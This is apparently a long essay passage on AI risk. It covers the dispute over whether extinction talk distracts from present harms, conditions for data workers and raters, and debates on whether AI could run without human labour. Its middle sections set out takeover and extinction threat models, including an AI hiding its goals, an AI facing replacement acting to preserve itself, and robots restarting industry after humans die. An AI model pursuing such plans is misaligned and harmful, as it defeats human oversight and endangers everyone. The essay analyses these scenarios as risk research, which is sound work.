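3. Therefore, talk of existential risk distracts from the harm that AI does today.

They asked whether each effect was real, whether talk of existential risk had caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms. Investment in generative AI, for example, grew nearly eightfold in a year to reach $25.2 billion. But they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this growth, and that it also explains why more people started to worry about extinction. Technology executives have a lot of influence over policy, but so did tobacco and energy executives, who usually played down the dangers of their products.

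On legislation, they cite California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who in 2024 signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models. Bareis and colleagues discuss the vetoed bill as a sign that fear of catastrophe had begun to shape American policy. Both interpretations have some merit, since the bill took up a good deal of the legislature's time but failed, while bills about present harms became law.

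Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that attention is a fixed quantity. They cite Google searches for AI ethics, which had held steady or grown by 2023, and the continued funding of organisations that work on it. But interest in present harms might have grown even faster without the talk of extinction. They concede that there are probably some trade-offs. For instance, removing biased material from training data helps with a present harm but may do little to prevent an AI takeover.

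Risto Uuk, one of the seven philosophers and social scientists behind the analysis, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about existential risk. Readers can check the group's arguments for themselves, so his job is no reason to dismiss them. A bigger limitation is that the group mostly uses deepfakes, bias and misinformation as examples. They say almost nothing about mining, air pollution or data work, so they answer the general argument much better than the version about AI's material harms.

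### What happens when people read about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the idea on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in total, all American except for 1,500 British participants in the May experiment. Some read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in style.

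The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. Every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Headlines about extinction did make people more worried about it, raising their rating of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June.

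In February the same headlines also raised the rating for immediate harms by 0.18, the opposite of what distraction would produce. In June the rise was smaller and could have been due to chance. The only sign of distraction came in May, when readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the large number of hypotheses, this difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

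The June experiment was the largest, with 4,800 participants, and found a rise of 0.11 points instead of a drop. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a fall as large as the one in May is unlikely, though a small one remains possible.

The paper's title slightly overstates these results. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further than both the title and Hoes, treating the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

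They fall far short of proving that. Reading five headlines once is very different from following the news for several years. The immediate harms that Hoes and Gilardi emphasise are bias, misinformation and job losses, so we can learn little from their results about whether people would lose interest in polluted air or underpaid data workers. Most importantly, a participant can rate every danger nine out of ten, while governments and charities have to choose which dangers to address.

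Research on campaigning gives another reason to doubt that fear of extinction crowds out the public's other concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found more concern when the subject was closer to daily life, such as jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, people who want the public to oppose superintelligence have a practical reason to talk about present harms too.

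### Laws, money and careers

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between individuals and institutions. On this reading, the experiments are evidence against a simple theory that individuals get distracted, but they don't show what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can hide well-documented social and environmental harms. Bareis and colleagues give examples of that influence. In September 2023, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament. A year later, Bengio became chair of a working group on the EU's code of practice for AI.

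These examples show that risk researchers gained attention, but not that anyone else lost it. Political events since then allow a rough test, because if the two causes compete, present harms should get more attention when existential risk gets less. Attention to existential risk did fall in 2025. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) observed that policymakers at that year's AI summit in Paris had moved away from the subject, and welcomed the change because resources were limited.

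In the United States, however, efforts to address present harms did not obviously benefit. Biden's order had covered civil rights, competition, labour and discrimination as well as the reporting duties for large models, and Trump revoked all of it. This suggests that the two causes often share an opponent in people who want less AI regulation of any kind. If the causes were rivals, one would have expected a different outcome, though a single decision in one country can't settle the question.

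Brookings also relied on a forecast when it advised putting present harms first. In July 2025 it said there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents could soon do AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician, which left plenty of time to prepare for superintelligence. METR has since found that AI was probably speeding up research at Anthropic, so that forecast is out of date. Present harms may still deserve to come first, but anyone who argues this now needs a reason other than having plenty of time.

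O'Sullivan says that donors in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible, have paid for a great deal of AI safety research, and that members have taken jobs in government and at leading AI companies. Whether the funding harmed other causes depends on what the donors would have paid for instead. Someone who gives money to prevent human extinction might otherwise have given it to pandemic prevention or malaria nets, but probably not to a union for data workers.

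Competition for researchers is more plausible. A doctoral student who spends four years on the goals of AI systems can't also spend them on the systems' water use, and O'Sullivan argues that young researchers go where the money and prestige are. Comparing grants, university posts and dissertation topics before and after 2023 would test this. Neither O'Sullivan nor Swoboda and colleagues offer such figures, so the charge of misplaced priority remains unproven in the competition for researchers, where it is most likely to be true.

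The best-documented trade-off came in 2026, when Bengio and colleagues dropped the environment section from their report. How much was lost depends on whether the governments that read their report also read the United Nations report.

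## The human labour AI needs, and whether AI could do without it

The content moderators O'Sullivan describes belong to a much larger workforce, which nobody has managed to count. It includes people who label data and rate chatbots' answers, technicians in chip factories, electricians and miners. These workers matter to the debate about AI risk partly because they have claims, such as to fair pay and protection from harm, that critics say risk researchers overlook. They also matter because AI can't run without some of them, and as long as that is true, an AI system that killed everyone would destroy itself.

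### Who does the work

Kenya is one of the main centres of data work. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, surveyed 134 data workers there in December 2025. The most common pay was $200 to $300 a month, compared with a national average of $540, and about half worked 40 to 60 hours a week. Two-thirds saw graphic material, including 60 who saw it every day, and those who saw more of it were not paid more. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) found similar pay among 57 Kenyan data workers, after Meta ended its contract with the outsourcing company Sama and more than 1,000 people lost their jobs. Most earned at least the minimum wage for comparable work, but only two in ten of the men, and none of the women, earned enough to cover living costs plus the internet, electricity and insurance that self-employed workers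 pay for themselves.

The main problem for data workers in Egypt is a shortage of hours. *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) found that they earned an average of $1.22 an hour, slightly more than the typical Egyptian wage, but spent only about 12 hours a week on the platforms. They therefore made $59 a month, well under half the minimum wage, and three in four depended on platform work to pay their bills. Some of their tasks, such as posting fake likes, have little to do with building AI.

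American data workers earn more but face some of the same problems. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey of 160 of them by the union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, found a median wage of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid anything for that time. The American and Kenyan surveys both recruited through workers' organisations and social media, so they may include too many workers with complaints. But both found that the work is insecure and that many people can't live on the pay.

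Specialists can earn much more. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which collects job advertisements, put the median rate for AI safety work and "red-teaming" (trying to provoke a model into harmful or mistaken answers) open to US residents at $90 an hour in early December 2026. An advertised rate doesn't guarantee any hours, though. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) follows a writer called Katya who had lost her marketing work to AI. The data company Mercor hired her to write model answers and detailed criteria for judging them, alongside several hundred other people, but nobody told her whose AI she was training. The project stopped two days after she started, and a manager later announced that it was over.

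Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work through its platform each week. In *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, Hendrix (2026) interviews Posada, a Yale researcher who studied Venezuelans taking up data work during their country's economic collapse. Posada sees similar gig-work terms spreading to doctors and lawyers.

Data workers have little power to improve these terms. SOMO, a Dutch group that studies multinational companies, cites reports from September 2025 that the contractor GlobalLogic fired people who worked on Google's Gemini models after they complained about pay and conditions. Workers in Dublin whose employer trains AI for Meta went on strike in January 2026. Governments have paid little attention to data workers. GIZ (2026), the German development agency, observes that Sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and Southeast Asia are crucial to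 AI development but absent from policy discussions about workers' welfare. Offshore workers in other industries have faced the same problems for decades, so talk of superintelligence is unlikely to be the main cause.

Chip technicians, electricians and miners are harder to study as AI workers because most of them also serve other industries. A copper miner doesn't know whether the metal will end up in a data centre or a washing machine. But Tubaro draws a parallel between mining and data work, and it extends to their supply chains. The companies that lead AI development buy both cheaply through many layers of suppliers, and poorer countries bear most of the social harm.

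### Human raters in safety training

Risk researchers have their own reason to care about data workers, because developers rely on these workers to make AI safer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare a model's answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developer then trains the model to give more answers like those raters prefer. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which describes the model and its safety tests, has a section on these workers. In the passage ConductAtlas reproduces, the company says they do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a news report about missing safeguards on the platforms these workers use, gives an idea of the scale of this work.

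Many raters work in conditions that make careful judgement difficult. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey, 87% said they were regularly given tasks without adequate training. Of those who worked to an estimated time, more than half thought it was often too short to do the task accurately. A rater with no time to check the facts may choose whichever answer sounds more confident, and the model would then learn to sound confident. Mistakes caused by the same time pressure may all favour the same kind of answer, so they would not cancel out over millions of ratings as random mistakes largely do.

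*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises a similar worry about exhausted or distressed raters, but offers no direct evidence that their condition has affected any particular model. It calls for audits to find out. If the audits found an effect, longer deadlines and better support for raters would count as safety measures. In this case at least, people who worry about present harms and people who worry about AI takeover would both want those changes.

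### Which workers does AI need to keep running?

Data workers provide much less protection against AI takeover than power-station engineers do. If every rater quit tomorrow, developers would have trouble improving their models, but the existing ones would keep running. Most data centres would soon lose power, however, if everyone who runs the grid quit. Chip-factory technicians fall in between, because AI could use its existing chips for several years before needing new ones. Miners become essential only when stocks of metal and scrap run out.

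People who want to protect workers and people who want to preserve AI's dependence on them may disagree about automation. A union might welcome robots that take over dangerous work underground, provided the miners get other jobs. Anyone who sees AI's need for human miners as a safeguard would consider the same robots a small loss of safety. But keeping people in dangerous jobs as a precaution against AI would be perverse, so this safeguard will probably weaken even if everyone understands its value.

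### Would an AI system that killed everyone destroy itself?

Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a highly capable AI would look at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, replies that both sides can lose such a conflict, because AI depends on human labour. People run the power stations and make the replacement parts. AI chips last about five to seven years, and the engineers who make new ones learn much of what they know through apprenticeship and experience. An AI system that killed all these people would soon stop running.

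AI Impacts accepts that a superintelligence might work out how to do everything itself, but argues that it couldn't be confident without practice and would be risking its whole future on untested skills. Practising would expose it, because people would notice an AI system making its own chips much more easily than they would discover that it was lying about its goals. It could try to persuade or enslave the workers it needed until it had learned their skills. But getting all the relevant people, in many countries, would be much harder than winning over a small group of its own choosing.

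AI Impacts acknowledges that the argument applies only to AI with long-term goals. A system that didn't care about the future would have no reason to protect itself, although it would also have less reason to seize power. The argument also depends on the system being able to wait safely. If it expected its developers to replace it next month with a successor that had different goals, it might prefer a 10% chance of survival now to no chance later. It could also overestimate its abilities and kill everyone, then fail to survive without them. AI Impacts gives a good reason to think that a patient, well-informed AI system wouldn't kill everyone suddenly, but a desperate or mistaken one might.

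Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, asked whether AI could cause human extinction, leaving aside whether it would try. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, says the team began with the hypothesis that no scenario would show AI to be conclusively an extinction threat. They ended up thinking that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible. An AI system would need four things:

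1. the objective of causing extinction;
2. control over the physical systems that pose the threat;
3. the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
4. the ability to carry on without people to support it.

The team concluded that an attempt would fail if any of these four was missing. Vermeer thinks developers could plausibly create a system with all four, perhaps by accident. He still opposes stopping AI development, because people care a great deal about its benefits.

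To cause human extinction, an AI system would have to keep acting after the society that maintained it had collapsed, because some people would survive the initial collapse. It wouldn't have to sustain itself indefinitely. A system with its own power supply and a few years of life left in its chips might last long enough without being able to make new ones. So AI's dependence on chip engineers gives it a reason not to cause extinction, but doesn't necessarily make extinction impossible.

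### What self-sufficient AI would have to do

In January 2026 Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, defined the point at which killing everyone would no longer be suicide for AI. AI is self-sufficient if, after every human suddenly died, AI systems and their machines could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely. They would have to:

- maintain the power supply, the chips and the buildings that house them;
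- replace whatever wears out, including the chips and the robots that do the repairs;
- expand, first by making their software more efficient and later by mining quartz, turning it into silicon wafers and chips, and building more data centres and power plants;
- adapt to shortages of materials, to heat and pollution from their own industry, and to rare dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

Cotra proposed this test because people were arguing over whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 already counted as "artificial general intelligence", a term she thinks is too easy to water down. Her test depends on what people have built as well as on how capable AI is. A very capable system would fail it if people still did all the work at the power stations and had never given it enough robots. Cotra sees this dependence as an advantage. She expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate their work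 as soon as they can, and anyone who doubts that has a real disagreement with her about the future.

Cotra thought self-sufficient AI was possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. But self-sufficiency matters mainly to the risk of extinction. AI might take control while it still depended on human workers, so she warned against waiting for self-sufficiency before taking precautions.

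### Could AI restart after the grid failed?

AI might not need to be self-sufficient before everyone died if it could rebuild industry afterwards. Sceptics answer that the electricity grid would fail within days, and that without electricity AI couldn't operate the robots it needed to restore power.

Those who think a restart is possible imagine it beginning much smaller, with one AI system, as capable as a brilliant human scientist, running on a single chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots would collect more chips and panels from nearby houses, and later from large data centres, and each new set would run another copy of the AI. The robots would also repair each other. Solar panels last about thirty years. Chips might last for decades, far longer than AI Impacts assumes, if the robots kept them cool and free of dust.

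Eventually the copies build a simpler chip industry. They might draw circuits with electron beams, which is too slow to compete in today's market but uses machines that are much easier to build. With no competitors, AI could fill enormous warehouses with these machines and accept slower production.

A sceptic can accept much of this story without giving up the original objection, because a system that starts with its own solar power never faces a blackout, unlike a data centre that depends on the grid. A leading AI chip draws around 700 watts, while a typical 400-watt panel averages perhaps 70 watts over day and night, so each chip would need about ten panels and some batteries. A model that needed eight chips would require a small solar farm of about eighty panels. That is feasible, but many solar systems shut down when the grid does, so a robot would have to rewire them first.

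The assumption about the two robots is harder to accept. From the first day they would have to climb onto roofs, cut cables, carry servers and mend each other, in buildings designed for people. Robots this capable could probably already do a lot of the work for which AI depends on people today. A restart therefore seems plausible mainly if AI is already close to self-sufficient. It would let AI survive if AI fell somewhat short of Cotra's test, but not if AI had only today's robots.

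### Ten years or fifty?

In an *Asterisk* debate with Lee, Cotra again thought self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee's long forecast rests on doubts about how quickly robots will spread, which come from his reporting on them. He wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary intelligence within ten years, so the rapid software gains of 2026 do little to refute him. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship's small delivery robots were bringing people lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but most places still don't have its robots. He suspects that maintenance costs and thin profit margins held them back. Once a humanoid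 robot can do everything a person can, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to get to hundreds of millions of affordable ones.

#### Robot repair

Lee's strongest objection concerns durability. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. Suppose a robot works for f days between breakdowns and each repair takes r days of robot labour, including the work of making spare parts. Then

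share of robot labour spent on repairs = r / f

If robots repair each other, and each one breaks down after seven working days and takes one day of labour to fix, they spend a seventh of their working time on repairs. If each repair takes seven days, they spend all their working time on repairs, and adding more robots doesn't help. Self-sufficient AI needs each repair to take much less labour than a robot provides between breakdowns. We can't learn either quantity from a video of a robot folding laundry.

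Cotra thinks robots' "brains" limit them more than their bodies do, as she believes was true of self-driving cars. Better software would make existing robots more useful, and it might reduce r by making them better mechanics, but it would do less to help with a motor that wears out in a week. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots could be very useful even with hands much worse than human ones, since people could redesign machines to have bigger knobs. So the two might agree fairly quickly if somebody published good figures on how long robots last in ordinary use.

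#### Scattered tasks

Cotra asked Lee whether millions of robots might soon do nearly everything, with only a few thousand people doing the rest. He said no, because the remaining work would be spread all over the world. People climb telephone poles to replace cables, crawl under floors to connect them, cut down trees and work in mines. If AI needs a mineral from a particular mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do whatever the robots can't.

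Suppose the supply chain has 100,000 sites, and robots do all the work at each one except 1% of one person's full-time job. The remaining work adds up to only 1,000 full-time jobs. But if every site needs its own person on hand, AI still depends on 100,000 people.

Travelling repair crews would reduce that number, and stockpiles that let a site stand idle until a crew arrived would reduce it too. AI could also abandon many sites. Today's supply chains serve billions of customers and aim for low costs, while an AI system that cared only about its own survival could use a cruder chip that needed fewer materials. Lee is probably right that an industry organised as it is now couldn't run with a few thousand people, but Cotra's scenario may not need an industry organised that way.

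#### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how that workers use but haven't written down. To show how much it matters, Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving behind the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity could need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault.

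Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge before anyone disappears, because they can make money by automating the work. She adds that AI may become so good at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Mercor's projects show that companies will pay to have people's knowledge recorded. Katya and her colleagues were writing down what makes an answer good, which professionals often know but have never spelled out. More than half of the American data workers in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs. But Mercor's projects mostly cover office work, which produces text that someone can grade. A technician's ability to recognise a fault from the sound of a pump is harder to put into a list of criteria. Cameras and sensors might capture some of it, if the chipmakers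 agreed to install them and share the recordings.

Trial and error is also slow in a chip factory. A wafer takes roughly three months to go through all the stages, so a factory that learned only from finished chips could learn from about four rounds a year. Measuring wafers between stages and running experiments in parallel would speed this up. AI that already had the technicians' knowledge might keep a factory going with few interruptions, but AI that had to rediscover it could easily need years, while its existing chips were wearing out. Lee admits he doesn't know the semiconductor industry well enough to hold a strong view.

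#### Profit motives

Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay automation within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology was good enough. The industry likes new technology, and AI companies could take over the work of suppliers who were slow to change.

Lee thinks profit will lead companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job and then stop. It is usually cheaper to bolt a simple robot to the factory floor and pay someone to bring it parts than to buy a humanoid robot that can walk over and fetch them. Production can grow enormously this way while people remain essential.

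Low wages strengthen his argument. If someone will do the last 1% of a job for a dollar or two an hour, a company has little reason to pay an engineer to automate it. By the same reasoning, better pay for the people AI depends on would give companies more reason to replace them.

An AI system that sought independence, by contrast, would value the last 1% whatever it cost. Robots that replaced the final few workers at a heavy loss would therefore be worth investigating. Cotra suggests that developers watch current models for similar signs, because a model trying to take over would probably take steps to become less dependent on people.

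### Counting down from 30 million

Suppose that Cotra's "tens of millions" of necessary workers are 30 million, and that the danger becomes acute at 1,000, when the volunteers or prisoners she worries about might be enough. The number of times the figure has to halve is

log₂(30,000,000 / 1,000) = log₂(30,000) ≈ 15

The number would have to halve every eight months to get there in ten years, or every 40 months to get there in 50. As a rough comparison, farming's share of American employment fell from about 40% in 1900 to about 2% in 2000, a little over four halvings.

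Growth makes the task harder. If the AI industry doubled in size every two years, it would be 32 times as large after ten. The labour needed for each unit of AI would then have to halve 20 times, or once every six months.

Those rates make Cotra's forecast look very ambitious, but the number of people AI needs can fall much faster than the number employed to support it. Farm jobs disappeared gradually as farmers bought machines and young people moved to the cities. If a software update made millions of existing robots good at general repair work, many workers would become unnecessary at once, but employment statistics wouldn't show this if employers kept those workers on for years.

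A takeover becomes easier as AI needs fewer people to cooperate, even if it still needs some. If one person in 10,000 would willingly work for an AI system that had seized power, it would have about 800,000 willing workers worldwide. That would be far too few if it needed 30 million, but more than enough if it needed 100,000.

Cotra points out that how much power these people have also depends on the skills their work requires. A thousand particular chip engineers would be very hard to replace if they refused to work. A thousand people who only had to follow instructions through an earpiece would have much less power, because AI could find another thousand.

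Nobody has measured the number. AWU-CWA and TechEquity couldn't even establish how many data workers there are worldwide, because technology companies publish so little about them. To track the number, as Cotra proposes, someone would first have to map everything that goes into producing AI, including how automated TSMC's factories and the power stations already are. Epoch AI has started on the research side with a list of more than sixty AI development tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far AI can automate it. A similar list for chips, power and mining would require factory visits and cooperation from companies that guard their methods closely.

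Cotra and Lee would both track the production, cost and ease of repair of humanoid robots, and how quickly robot hands improve. But they would interpret some results differently. If specialised machines spread quickly but humanoid robots stayed rare, Cotra would still see automation taking over more of the work, while Lee would take it as a sign that people remained essential for the last few per cent of the work.

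Even a good map of the human labour AI depends on might not show when AI had stopped needing people. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which robots do most of the work, people still help with some of it, and nobody is sure whether the robots could manage alone. Running the factories and power stations without people for a while would be the obvious test, but it would also give AI the practice that, according to AI Impacts, it would need before it could kill everyone without endangering itself.

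## How fast machines could build their own industry

Replacing the tens of millions of people AI depends on would take a great many robots, which people currently build. Human labour has always limited how fast industry can grow, because a company that keeps buying machines eventually runs out of workers to operate them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI and dexterous robots could remove this limit. If AI and robots could replace nearly all skilled workers, machines could mine ore, make parts, and build more robots, factories and power plants, leading to an industrial explosion.

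The speed of this growth matters a great deal to the dispute about AI takeover, because it helps determine whether the two or three years that *AI 2027* allows for the build-up are realistic. Most estimates are of how long the machines would take to double in number once AI and robots can do all the physical work. They don't address Lee's doubts about how soon robots could do without people.

### Three stages

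Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides the process into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, much as in the society Lee imagines. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They expect better work to double output, better-run companies to triple it, and office workers who move into manual jobs after AI takes their old ones to double it again.

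That estimate looks too high. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, compares average and excellent factories. A plant that outperforms 90% of its industry produces about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. But only about a third of the variation between plants comes from things AI could improve, such as management. The rest comes from prices, location and measurement errors. Doubling the number of workers wouldn't double output either, unless half the machines had been idle.

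In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. The factories together must be able to make everything they contain, but no single robot needs to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots could then double in about a year, whereas the most recent doubling took six years. In the third stage, very small machines double in number in days or weeks, a guess based largely on how fast insects and rats breed.

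Growth would speed up because products usually get cheaper as companies make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar expect, from the history of other industries, that the number of robots will double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles. If it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each, the next three would take six months each, and the three after that three months each. The fifteenth doubling would take about three weeks and would end less than six years after the start, with about 33,000 times as many robots. This is the hyperbolic growth that Thorstad distrusts, and it can't continue for long. Davidson and Hadshar point out that some other kind of machine, whose cost falls more slowly, could slow the whole expansion.

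### Two estimates of the doubling time

The one-year figure for autonomous factories comes from two rough calculations. One asks how quickly today's factories could produce their own value in new equipment:

doubling time = value of physical capital / value of yearly output

American manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so the answer is about two years. (The note prints both figures in billions, which can't be right, since *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* puts all private plant and equipment in the United States at about $27 trillion.)

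Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the result. Complex factories take more than a year to build, and the calculation leaves out the cost of labour, but automated factories could run day and night. Better management by AI might also shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Their final estimate is a doubling time of a year or less.

The formula slightly overestimates the time in one respect, because it assumes that only the original factories do the building. If each new factory starts contributing as soon as it opens, growth compounds and two years becomes about 1.4. But the formula also omits the need to replace worn-out equipment, which would lengthen the time.

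The other calculation is of how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock and is twice as productive as the average worker could do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months.

But that price is based on a manufacturer that already has a factory and spreads the cost of the building over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, the manufacturer would have to recover that cost in one year, which would make the factory's contribution to the price ten times as large. Doubling in five months would also mean building new factories in weeks, at enormous expense. These problems mostly disappear at a doubling time of about two years, so Davidson and Hadshar raise their estimate to between one and two years. They then lower it to about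 one year because they assume that half the cost of a robot is for human thinking that AI could do almost for free.

They are right to trust this second calculation less than the first, because the two corrections are large, change the estimate in opposite directions, and are both guesses. The appendix with the calculations ends by suggesting "a few years", rather than months or decades, which is a safer reading of the evidence than the one year in the summary.

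Both calculations also assume that the robots' owners reinvest everything they earn in more robots. In the comments under an online copy of *The Industrial Explosion*, one of the two researchers acknowledges that people now reinvest only about 20% of output. If that continued, each doubling would take five times as long.

### Counting what every industry needs

A factory can't expand faster than its suppliers, but neither calculation follows the supply chain back to the mine and the power station. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) traces the chain using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

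The calculation needs two tables. Table A lists what each industry uses up to make a dollar's worth of its product. Table B lists the equipment and buildings it must have in place to make a dollar's worth a year. If x is the yearly output of every industry and they all grow at the same rate g, then

x = Ax + gBx

If nobody consumes anything, everything the economy makes either gets used up in production (Ax) or becomes new equipment (gBx). The fastest possible growth rate is the g at which these two uses add up to total output.

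Imagine an economy with only two industries, machines and energy, and these tables:

A = [[0.1, 0.1], [0.3, 0.2]]  B = [[1, 2], [0, 0]]

The left-hand column of each table describes the machine industry. Making a dollar's worth of machines uses up 10 cents' worth of machines and 30 cents' worth of energy, and requires a dollar's worth of machines on the factory floor. The right-hand column describes the energy industry. Producing a dollar's worth of energy uses up 10 cents' worth of machines and 20 cents' worth of energy, and requires two dollars' worth of machines. The bottom row of B is zero because factories are not built out of energy.

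Suppose this economy makes $100 of machines a year. It needs $37.50 of energy, which covers $30 for the machine industry and $7.50 for the energy industry itself. The two industries use up $13.75 of machines, so $86.25 of new ones are left over. The stock of machines already at work is $100 in the machine industry and $75 in the energy industry. So

g = 86.25 / 175 ≈ 0.49 a year

and the economy doubles in ln 2 / 0.49, or about 1.4 years. With hundreds of industries this is too laborious to do by hand, but a computer can rearrange the equation as x = g(I − A)⁻¹Bx, where I is the identity matrix. The growth rate is then one divided by the largest eigenvalue of (I − A)⁻¹B. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix multiplies a mix of outputs whose proportions it leaves unchanged.) In this example the eigenvalue is about 2.03, which again gives 0.49.

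The example also shows what slows such an economy down. If every industry needed twice as much equipment, g would halve and the doubling time would rise to 2.8 years. If only the energy industry needed twice as much, the doubling time would rise to 2.0 years. A delay of L years between making a machine and putting it to work changes the equation to

g × e^(gL) = 0.49

so a one-year delay also raises the doubling time to about 2.0 years. Delays matter more when growth is fast. If the machines were four times as productive, the doubling time would fall from 17 months to 4 without the delay, but only from 24 months to 10 with it.

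### Binder's results

Binder used the US government's tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries. He replaced human workers with robots and computer chips, subtracted the equipment that wears out each year, and assumed no new technology apart from the AI and robots. He found that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included. Tables for other rich countries give similar results.

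The cost of robots has little effect on how fast the economy could grow. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and, by working almost continuously, replaces about four full-time employees. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* also includes a case in which replacing workers takes ten times as much spending on robot bodies and ten times as much computing power. The economy still doubles in just over two years in that case, even if factories keep their present hours, because most of what a growing economy has to build is ordinary machinery, metalworks and buildings, which it would need with or without robots.

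Binder's calculations give different doubling times for different assumptions:

| Assumptions | Time to double |
|---|---|
| Today's methods, factories working emergency hours, all output reinvested | about 11 months |
| The same, with construction delays and costlier mining and energy | 1.2 years |
| The same, with people consuming part of the output | 2.2 years |
| Methods redesigned for cheap robot labour, all output reinvested | 4 to 8 months |

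Some of the redesigned methods in the bottom row are very old. For seventy years, manufacturers have saved labour by buying more equipment, which makes sense when workers are expensive. But an economy that can build its own workers grows fastest when it needs little equipment. Binder calculates in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* that the American economy of 1947 could have grown more than twice as fast as today's if its labour had been free.

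All these figures are for an economy that already makes the right things. The present one makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery, and changing that takes time. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* models the change industry by industry while keeping people's consumption at its present level. In the model, machinery and metal production double within months. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest important sector, taking about four years to double because they are already large and need a lot of equipment. Their next doubling takes about two years.

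The physical timing in *AI 2027* is plausible only if AI quickly invents much better ways of making things. On Binder's figures, the economy wouldn't yet have doubled its electricity supply three years after full automation, let alone covered the prairies with solar panels. But the same figures are stronger evidence against the view that mines and factories will hold AI back for many decades after robots can do the work. They imply a delay of more like five to ten years from that point.

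### How fast can a power supply copy itself?

Because energy production grows so slowly, Binder examines it separately in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*. The energy payback time of a power source is how long it has to run to produce the energy that went into building it. He calculates about 1.57 years for today's large solar farms. Even an economy that spent all its power on building more solar farms could then expand its supply by at most 1/1.57, or 64%, a year. In general,

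growth rate ≤ 1 / energy payback time

Greater intelligence can't overcome this limit without a better power source. When Binder includes the other industries, an economy that runs entirely on solar power doubles in about 1.4 years. One that keeps burning fossil fuels could double in about seven months under the same assumptions, but it would emit vast amounts of carbon dioxide. Lemoine (2025) uses a more abstract economic model in *Energy and Growth* and reaches a compatible conclusion. The paper finds that only a manufactured energy source, such as solar panels, can fuel growth in the long run, and only if it returns enough energy or if robots can build both it and themselves.

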